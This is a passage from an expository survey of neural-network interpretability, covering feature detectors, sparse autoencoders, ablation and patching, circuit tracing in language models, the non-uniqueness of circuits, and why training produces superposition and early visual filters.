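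A unit that only added up edges in suitable orientations might pass all these tests, so the team also drew angles made from two straight lines. These activated the unit when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. The activation rose further as the corner became rounder, as expected of a curve detector. The drawings also revealed a weakness, in that barely visible changes in radius or orientation could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

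Two years earlier, Pospisil and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet using 362 simple white shapes that physiologists had used to study V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. They fitted each unit's activations with a model that has a preferred curvature and position on the shape's outline. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the activations of one second-layer unit, which responds most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. The best V4 neuron reached 0.76 on the same kind of fit. In a network with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units exceeded 0.5, and none came close to the best units in the trained network. Selectivity for curved outlines therefore occurs outside InceptionV1, and most of it comes from training.

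### From units to features in language models

Units in language models are harder to describe. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate units in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of questions were all about the meaning of a song, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out or handing over small objects. Anyone who had used only one collection would have given the unit a clear but wrong label.

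Two annotators independently looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences that most strongly activated one of 25 randomly chosen units. Both found one in 80 per cent of the sets, compared with 14 per cent for sentences drawn at random. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Random directions, which mix all 768 units in arbitrary proportions, seemed just as meaningful as single units, with patterns in 82 per cent of sets.

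Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the sentences furthest in a given direction tend to be neighbours and share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. Yet some directions did have a stable meaning. For about 2 per cent of the unit-word pairs they tested, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the unit's activation rose.

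The obvious remedy is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for units each tied to a particular next word, and found that the top examples for each unit came from at least two different kinds of source. The illusion may not arise for such units because their link to a word does not depend on the text's subject. But the paper acknowledges that a unit could be active only in a narrow context.

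Many units truly respond to several unrelated things, and more varied text does not help in describing them. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by letting features share units. Under superposition, a feature is a direction across many units, and researchers have to find that direction before they can describe it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for such directions. It takes the activations x of one layer, converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild x from the list:

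x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant and each d is the direction of one feature. This is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding applied to a layer's activations instead of pixels, except that the autoencoder computes the strengths in one pass rather than searching for the best ones for each input. Some versions also replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the few largest strengths. Colin and colleagues, for example, turned 768 activations per image patch into 7,680 possible features, of which at most 38 could be active at once.

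In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to split 512 units of a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In InceptionV1, the same method has found more curve detectors, at orientations between those of the known units.

Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-4 passages of text along with a unit's activation at each word, and asked for a short label. GPT-4 then predicted the unit's activations on other passages from the label alone. A label scored 1 if the predictions matched the real activations perfectly, and about 0 if they were unrelated. Of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL,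 an older model, just over 1,000 had labels that scored at least 0.8. Researchers now apply similar procedures to the features from sparse autoencoders, often with an easier test in which a model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

A feature's label can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the labels scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a feature can closely follow a particular word. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that labels based on the text that activates a feature often failed to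 describe how artificially strengthening the feature changed the model's output. Labels that also drew on the output did better.

People can also be confidently wrong. In the main part of their study, Colin and colleagues tested features from six image networks on 377 people. Participants saw examples of a feature, then either clicked where it would be active in a new picture or described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking was 86 for a network trained to name objects, but only 71 for DINOv2, a newer network that learns from images without labels. People's descriptions also agreed least for DINOv2's features. Yet participants were more confident about DINOv2 than about any other network.

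### Strong responses and importance

Even an accurate description of what activates a unit leaves open whether the network needs the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed, then compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity,

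(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only for cats scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter most to a network by removing units and measuring the damage to its performance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In one trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. They concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how networks work, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler features such as edges.

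Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also looked at each class separately. In a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Across the layer, the more selective a unit was, the more accuracy fell on the class most affected by its removal.

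Both results can therefore be true, because a selective unit matters a great deal to a few classes and hardly at all to the rest. Ablation also has limits. If several units do the same job, removing one may have no effect, and the experiment cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by adding a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the resulting networks showed that class selectivity is unnecessary and that learning it can impair performance. It may still help early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it is important for learning in the first passes through the data. Selectivity for simple features may also have different effects from selectivity for classes. *Selectivity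 considered harmful* (2020) cites a study by Ukita in which removing units with a strong preference for one orientation did more harm than removing units with a weak one.

Some units that look ordinary do nothing. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that none of the training photographs activated. Feature visualization still produced elaborate patterns for these channels, and nobody could tell them apart from the patterns for working channels. Geirhos and colleagues also cite a network by Lehky and Sejnowski whose units had receptive fields like those of edge detectors, but whose outgoing connections showed that the units helped to determine whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

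### Describing a whole network by its loss

Descriptive models can also cover an entire network without mentioning any of its units. The best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of text used in training. The loss here measures how badly the model predicts the next word or piece of a word, known as a token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted

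L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that would remain however large both became, because text is never fully predictable.

The formula can guide decisions about how to divide computation between model size and training data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. With about the same amount of computation, a model with 70 billion weights could train on 1.4 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.94. DeepMind built this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests.

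Like the bell-shaped curve for a place cell, the law summarizes many measurements in a few fitted numbers. It doesn't explain how a larger network makes better predictions, or why the loss should fall as a power of N and D. The fitted numbers are also less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data from a published graph and repeated the fit, which raised the constant from 1.69 to 1.82 and the exponent for D from 0.28 to 0.37.

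A scaling law also describes one way of training, so its numbers can change if the method does. An earlier law, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), implied that developers with more computing power should use most of it to make models larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced both results in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They traced the difference to whether the calculation included the computation in the network's last layer, how long the step size took to build up at the start of training, and whether the training settings suited each size of model.

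## Explaining how a network builds complex features from simple ones

Tuning curves show that a unit in InceptionV1 responds most to curves at a certain angle, but not how the network computes that response from pixels. To find out, researchers examine the weights, because each unit takes a weighted sum of earlier units' activations. If they know what the earlier units respond to, they can work out which features raise or lower the later unit's activation, and where in the image those features have to be. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a group of features and the weights between them a circuit, and argues that people can understand circuits if they study them closely enough.

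### Reading the weights between two features

In a convolutional network, the connection from one channel to another is a grid of weights, one for each position of the earlier feature relative to the later unit. The grids that feed the curve detectors are 5 by 5. An earlier feature excites the curve detector if it appears at a position with a positive weight, and inhibits the detector if the weight there is negative.

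Most of a full curve detector's input comes from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. When a simpler detector and the full one are tuned to the same orientation, the strong positive weights between them trace the shape of the curve, with zeros or small negative weights around it. A short piece of curve anywhere along that path therefore excites the full detector. When the two are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the path are negative.

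Suppose a full detector prefers arches and its path runs through five of the 25 positions. At each of the five, the weight is 1 from simple detectors for arches and −1 from simple detectors for upside-down arches. If each active simple detector has an activation of 1, a long arch activates the arch detectors at all five positions, for a total of 5. A wavy line might bend the right way at three positions and the wrong way at two, for a total of 3 − 2 = 1. The long arch gets a higher total because it keeps curving in the same direction. In the real network, the pattern of weights rotates with the detector's preferred orientation, so the same explanation applies to the whole family.

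A car detector in a later layer works on the same principle with more complex parts. Windows excite it at the top of its field and wheels excite it at the bottom. With invented weights, its grids might reduce to this:

| | Windows | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the field | +1 | −1 |
| Bottom of the field | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the unit also has an offset of −1. An upright car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A bicycle has only the wheels, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which becomes 0. The unit is active only when both parts are present and in the right places.

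Studying circuits can also reveal a design that descriptions of single units would miss. InceptionV1 has units that respond to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and later units then combine them. Some units along the way respond to a head joined to a neck, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side. A network could detect heads facing either way more crudely, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

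These readings are incomplete. In many of the circuits, including the one for curves, the network computes the connection in two steps. The published grids multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the stage in between, which sets negative values to zero. Each curve detector also has many smaller weights that nobody has explained. Units with several meanings are a bigger problem. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them connects 25 pairs of meanings at once, and a researcher cannot consider the pairs separately. This problem affects the car detector, because the next layer spreads its signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

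### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Someone studying thousands of weights may notice the ones that fit a pattern and overlook the rest. To test their own reading of the weights, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tried to build curve detectors themselves. They first traced the circuit back to the pixels, through five layers and more than 50,000 weights. Striped edge filters like those in V1 feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and simple curve detectors, and these feed the full curve detectors.

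They then wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units in a blank network according to this scheme, without any training. When the team showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-made detectors responded much like the trained ones.

The result shows that the scheme is enough to produce the right kind of curve detector. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) call it a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. That seems too strong. Any good curve detector responds to curves, however it works inside, so similar responses are only modest evidence that two detectors use the same algorithm. The trained weights are better evidence because they have the arrangement that the scheme requires. The comparison also used drawn curves, so it might have missed effects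 that the small unexplained weights have on photographs.

Whether other networks contain the same circuit is less certain. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in three other image networks, but they described this evidence as anecdotal. The evidence also concerns what the units detect, not how they detect it. Abbott's point about differently wired networks applies here, because units in different networks could detect the same curves through different circuits.

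### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" in a more exact sense than "how it works". *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) takes an account from biology and neuroscience in which a mechanism has parts whose activities and organisation in space and time produce the phenomenon. An explanation has to describe the parts, their activities and their organisation. A list of the units that are active when a network processes an image of a curve would identify parts but leave out their activities and organisation.

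The curve circuit meets these requirements fairly well. Its parts are the edge, line and curve units. Their activities are adding up weighted inputs and setting negative sums to zero. Its organisation is the order of the layers and the placement of positive and negative weights along the curve.

In the philosophers' account, scientists find mechanisms by splitting a capacity into simpler ones (decomposition), assigning each to a part of the system (localisation), and sometimes putting the parts back together in a working model (recomposition). The curve study did all three, and its hand-made network was the recomposition.

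Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study large trained networks in this way, as if they were organisms, because training gives their parts roles that no programmer planned. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Sticking a paper label that read "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the pixels behind a decision would point to the label but not explain why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Someone who knew about these units could have predicted the error.

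One objection is that artificial networks are not mechanisms. A mechanistic explanation is supposed to include every causally relevant part, but an artificial neuron is usually not a physical object. It is a set of numbers in a matrix multiplication, which a chip may carry out in many different ways. Rabiza concedes that explanations of networks are therefore only "mechanism sketches", which leave out physical detail on purpose. He also argues that a system can be a functional mechanism, defined by what its parts do and how they are organised, whatever they are made of. An example is Alan Turing's imaginary computer, which has a tape and a device that reads and writes on it.

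For most questions about networks, a sketch that leaves out the hardware is enough, because the same weights detect curves in the same way on any working chip. An explanation needs to include the hardware when it affects the outcome, for example when a self-driving car's processor is too slow to recognise an obstacle in time.

### What ablation and patching can show

A circuit diagram lets researchers predict what will happen if they change a part, and they can easily test these predictions in an artificial network. Olah reports that when his team removed InceptionV1's detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is better evidence for the circuit than a general loss of accuracy would be, because the circuit predicts which images the network should misclassify.

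When ablating a part causes damage, the network needed that part for those inputs, given everything else that was running, but the part may not carry out the whole computation. The amount of damage can also depend on the replacement value. If a unit's activation is usually about 5, setting it to 0 removes its information but also gives later units an input they may never have received, which may cause some of the damage. Researchers therefore often substitute the unit's average activation or its activation on a different input.

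In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies the activation of one part from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that part carries information about the difference.

The direction in which a researcher copies activations between runs affects what they may conclude. Suppose an output is on if either of two units, A or B, is on. Both units are on in the first run and off in the second. Copying A from the first run into the second turns the output on, so A is sufficient there. Copying A from the second run into the first changes nothing, because B is still on, so A is not necessary. Now suppose the output is on only if both units are on. The first copy has no effect, while the second turns the output off, so A is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who copied in only one direction would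 miss A's effect in one of these two networks.

Patching also cannot detect a part that behaves identically in both runs. If two prompts ask for the capitals of different countries, swapping activations between them may reveal where the model represents the country, but not where it represents the request for a capital.

### Tracing a computation in a language model

Reading the weights between units rarely works in language models, because so many of the units have several meanings. Anthropic's researchers instead build a substitute model with more readable parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

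Such models contain two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers process the information at each token with ordinary units. The substitute, or replacement model, keeps the attention layers but replaces the units in the MLP layers with features that are rarely active. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder predicts the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs, so it can replace their computation. Each feature reads its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. As in sparse coding, training penalises both errors and activity. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

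For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, with features as points and their effects on one another as arrows. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight from s to t. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 1.5, s contributes 3 to t. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input, just as the weighted inputs to a unit do.

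To make this arithmetic exact, the researchers fix the attention patterns (which tokens the model draws information from) at their values in the original model. They also add "error nodes", which supply the difference between the substitute's output and the original's. These nodes have effects but are left unexplained. The corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

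A complete graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of its points and reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku outputs "Austin". It might compute this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

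In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate "say a capital" features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate features that favour the word "Austin", which the model outputs. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which works alongside the route through Texas.

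The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers checked it against Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The team found stronger evidence for the middle step by running the Dallas prompt again, this time suppressing the Texas features and switching on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. The experiment shows that Haiku uses information about the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show that the graph includes everything that contributes to the choice.

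### How much the graphs capture

The substitute is much less accurate without the corrections for a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a small 18-layer model, using words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The best substitute chose the same next token as the model half the time. For Haiku, the normalised error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was 21.7 per cent. The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these successes showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

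They also checked whether the arrows predict the results of interventions in the original model. Across pairs of features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. The substitute model as a whole did worse. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in the layers after that. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single arrow than for a long chain of them.

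Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model selected that word by finding what followed "Aunt" the first time. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph can show the model copying the letter of the right answer without showing how it identified that answer as right.

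Letting features write to many layers can also distort the graph. Suppose that in the original model A activates B, and B activates C. A single feature for A could supply the outputs of both later steps directly. Training rewards this because the substitute then needs fewer active features, but step B would be missing from the graph. In a prompt about Copenhagen, a version whose features write to only one layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced that chain with features in the first layer. Because the method tends to hide intermediate steps, the Texas step is more believable when it does appear. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since it could be a longer path that the substitute has compressed.

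Researchers can also introduce errors when they label features. Arithmetic is one of the few areas where they can check a feature against every possible input, and Ameisen and colleagues found that relying on examples of text had led them to mislabel some arithmetic features. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

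Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since replicated the method on a simple mechanism. According to a review on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, participants in an Anthropic fellowship released an open library that now works with small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Outsiders can therefore repeat this kind of analysis, though these models, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, are far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026.

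### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than one circuit can reproduce the same network's behaviour and pass the intervention tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

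They ran every possible circuit in this network with all other units and connections removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for ways to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

A single unit can be interpreted as more than one logic gate. If a unit adds its two inputs, its activation is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The unit is an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and an AND gate if only those above 1.5 do. The rest of the circuit has to be consistent with this choice, which rules out many interpretations, but a great many remained in these networks.

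Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A without B" and for "B without A", and accepts either. The algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. For instance, when both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's "at least one" step is true, while both of the second's steps are false. They found 159 perfect matches between the network and these algorithms, including some for each algorithm.

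Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise added in training), so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. An explanation of curve detectors has to fit thousands of photographs and drawings, which should rule out many more rival explanations. But richer data may not rule them all out. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

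### The difficulty of searching for circuits

Nobody can test every possible circuit in a large network. Each unit is either in a circuit or not, so even 50 units allow 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the search problem are computationally intractable, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. No known method solves every case of such a problem without the running time exploding as the network grows, and for many of them even finding a good approximation is intractable. Méloux and colleagues take these results as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

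However, the proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Adolfi and his colleagues also identified more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently. Researchers can still find useful circuits with shortcuts such as pruning, but they usually cannot claim to have found the smallest circuit or the only one.

### When an algorithm matches any network

Researchers looking for a given algorithm inside a network rely on causal abstraction, a formal standard for when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. They first choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. To test the algorithm, they change one of its variables, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs.

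The swap from Texas to California follows the same logic. An algorithm for the task would have a variable for the state. If a researcher runs the algorithm on the Dallas prompt but replaces the state with the one from the Oakland prompt, it outputs "Sacramento". The network matches the algorithm on this swap if it also outputs "Sacramento" when the researcher replaces the activations that represent the state with those from the Oakland prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

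Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that this standard can become meaningless if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map will match the two. They obtained perfect scores for language models with random weights, which could not do the task in question. If the activations differ from one input to the next, a powerful enough map can use them to identify the input and look up whatever value the algorithm requires, so the network doesn't have to compute it.

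Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear maps, which treat each variable as a direction in the activations. This is reasonable if networks store features as directions, but the explanation then depends on that assumption. Restricting the maps also does not guarantee a single answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their many matches with simple maps that only sorted activations into ranges. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would at least show how much of a good score comes from the map.

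### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply to these objections is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. In a dispute that Méloux and colleagues describe, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching can activate a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as expected, but for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and manipulate the model.

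This is a good answer for some purposes. An engineer who wants to prevent CLIP's error with the labelled apple needs to know that certain units respond to both writing and pictures, and that changing them changes the classification. It hardly matters whether a second, equally accurate circuit diagram exists. But an intervention can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, which is a poor guide to what the network will do when nobody intervenes. Evidence that some units can be used to control a network therefore does not always show that they can be used to predict its behaviour.

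Those who do want a unique explanation need more than a preference for the simplest circuit, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring evidence that the parts an explanation leaves out make no causal difference. They also suggest judging an explanation by several kinds of evidence at once. The account of the curve detectors comes closest to this, since it draws on photographs, drawings, trained weights and a working copy.

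New inputs can also distinguish between explanations that agree on the old ones. For example, two circuits may both reproduce XOR on clean inputs but differ on noisy ones. If two explanations agree on every input and every intervention, they are equally useful for predicting or controlling the network. The choice between them still matters to someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses, but no further experiment of this kind could settle it.

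## Explaining why a network learns the features it learns

Even if two circuits fit every experiment equally well, a researcher can still ask why training should produce either of them. Researchers give an interpretive explanation of a feature by arguing that a good solution contains it, given the objective, data and constraints. The explanation also depends on training finding good solutions, an assumption researchers often leave unstated.

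Most explanations of why a brain developed as it did are conjecture, and nobody can rerun evolution to check them. Physics sets some of the constraints, such as the blur that limits how sharply an eye can see, but others are accidents of ancestry. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition*, the neuroscientist gives the brain's two-sided symmetry as an example of such an accident.

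With an artificial network, by contrast, anyone with enough computing power can change the loss, the training data or the architecture, train a new network and see whether the feature changes as the explanation predicts. If edge filters exist because photographs are full of edges, the same network should not develop them when trained on images without edges. Yet He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) found that interpretability researchers had concentrated on units and circuits and done relatively little work on objectives and constraints.

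### Why features share units

Two features are enough to show why training would produce superposition, the sharing of units by several features. Let each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A network has to store both in one hidden number, h, and then rebuild them. Suppose it uses the weights +1 and −1, has no offsets, and replaces negative outputs with zero:

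h = x₁ − x₂,  x̂₁ = max(0, h),  x̂₂ = max(0, −h)

| Features present | h | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², so its expected squared error is 2p². It could instead store the first feature perfectly and always output 0 for the second. Its error would then be 1 whenever the second feature is present, for an expected error of p. Sharing is better if 2p² < p, which means p < ½. When p is 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 with a feature dropped; when p is 0.8, it is 1.28 with sharing and 0.8 with a feature dropped.

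The result also depends on the architecture. If the network kept its negative outputs, it would output −1 for the absent feature whenever only one was present. The expected error would then be 2p, so sharing would never be better than dropping a feature. Offsets matter less. With an offset, a network that drops a feature can output that feature's average instead of 0, which reduces the error to p(1 − p). If both networks have offsets and the weights stay the same, sharing has the lower error only when p is below about 0.38.

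Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks of this kind on artificial data with more features. Each feature was absent with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the outer sum runs over the examples. In one series, the networks had to store five features of different importance in two hidden numbers. When the features were always present, training kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four, in two opposite pairs like the one above. At 90 per cent they stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks that kept their negative outputs never stored more features than they had hidden numbers, however rare the features were.

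The team also returned to the case of two features and one hidden number. They varied how rare the features were and how important the second was, from a tenth to ten times the importance of the first. They calculated the loss for keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and storing both in the hidden number, then trained ten networks at each setting. As the settings changed, the trained networks switched abruptly from one solution to another, in a pattern that resembled the calculated one.

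In the small example, all the error comes from features that occur together, so features that never do can share a hidden number without causing error. As expected, features that never occurred together in the experiments ended up in opposite directions, while those that always did ended up at right angles, where they do not interfere.

When the networks had two hidden dimensions, many training runs got stuck in a suboptimal geometry, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the version with the lowest loss. They also thought it very unclear how far the results would generalise to real networks.

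In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adjusted superposition without changing the data. They used weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With strong decay, small networks represented only the most frequent features. When they reversed the decay for features with small weights, pushing every feature's weights towards a standard size, the networks represented nearly all the features, though their representations overlapped.

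With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network left out, so it depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the loss came from overlaps between feature directions. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the network's width halves the interference. The loss fell roughly as 1/m across a wide range of feature frequencies, and Liu and colleagues found a similar trend in four families of open language models.

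This may explain the scaling laws that relate a language model's loss to its size. If designers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of weights N grows as the cube of the width m, so a loss that falls as 1/m also falls as N^(−1/3). This is close to the exponent of 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The evidence is weaker for language models than for the small networks, because it comes from comparing finished models rather than retraining them with more or less superposition.

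### A narrow layer and the shape of early filters

Jack Lindsey and three colleagues used retraining to explain why ganglion cells in the retina have round receptive fields while simple cells in V1 have oriented ones. Sparse coding gives a reason for the oriented fields, but not for the round ones earlier in the visual pathway.

*A unified theory of early visual representations from retina to cortex* (2019) trained convolutional networks to label small photographs. The first layers stood for the retina and the later ones for the cortex. A layer between them stood for the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than the retina has light receptors, and the paper varied the number of channels in this layer. When it had few channels, its units developed round centre-surround receptive fields, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer. When it had many, its own units developed oriented fields.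 The task and the photographs were the same in both cases, so the number of channels must have caused the difference.

The depth of the "cortex" also affected what the retinal units learned. When only a few layers followed, the units became specialised detectors that discarded much of the image, whereas with many layers they passed on a more faithful copy. Lindsey and his colleagues suggested that this could be why the retinas of small animals such as salamanders seem to extract particular features, while those of primates transmit a more general-purpose signal.

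Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs argued in 2023 that neuroscientists can use networks to ask why brains are as they are. For instance, people are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones. Networks trained to recognise faces have the same weakness, while networks trained to recognise objects largely do not. This makes it plausible that the human weakness comes from optimisation for recognising faces, and less plausible that any good visual system would have it.

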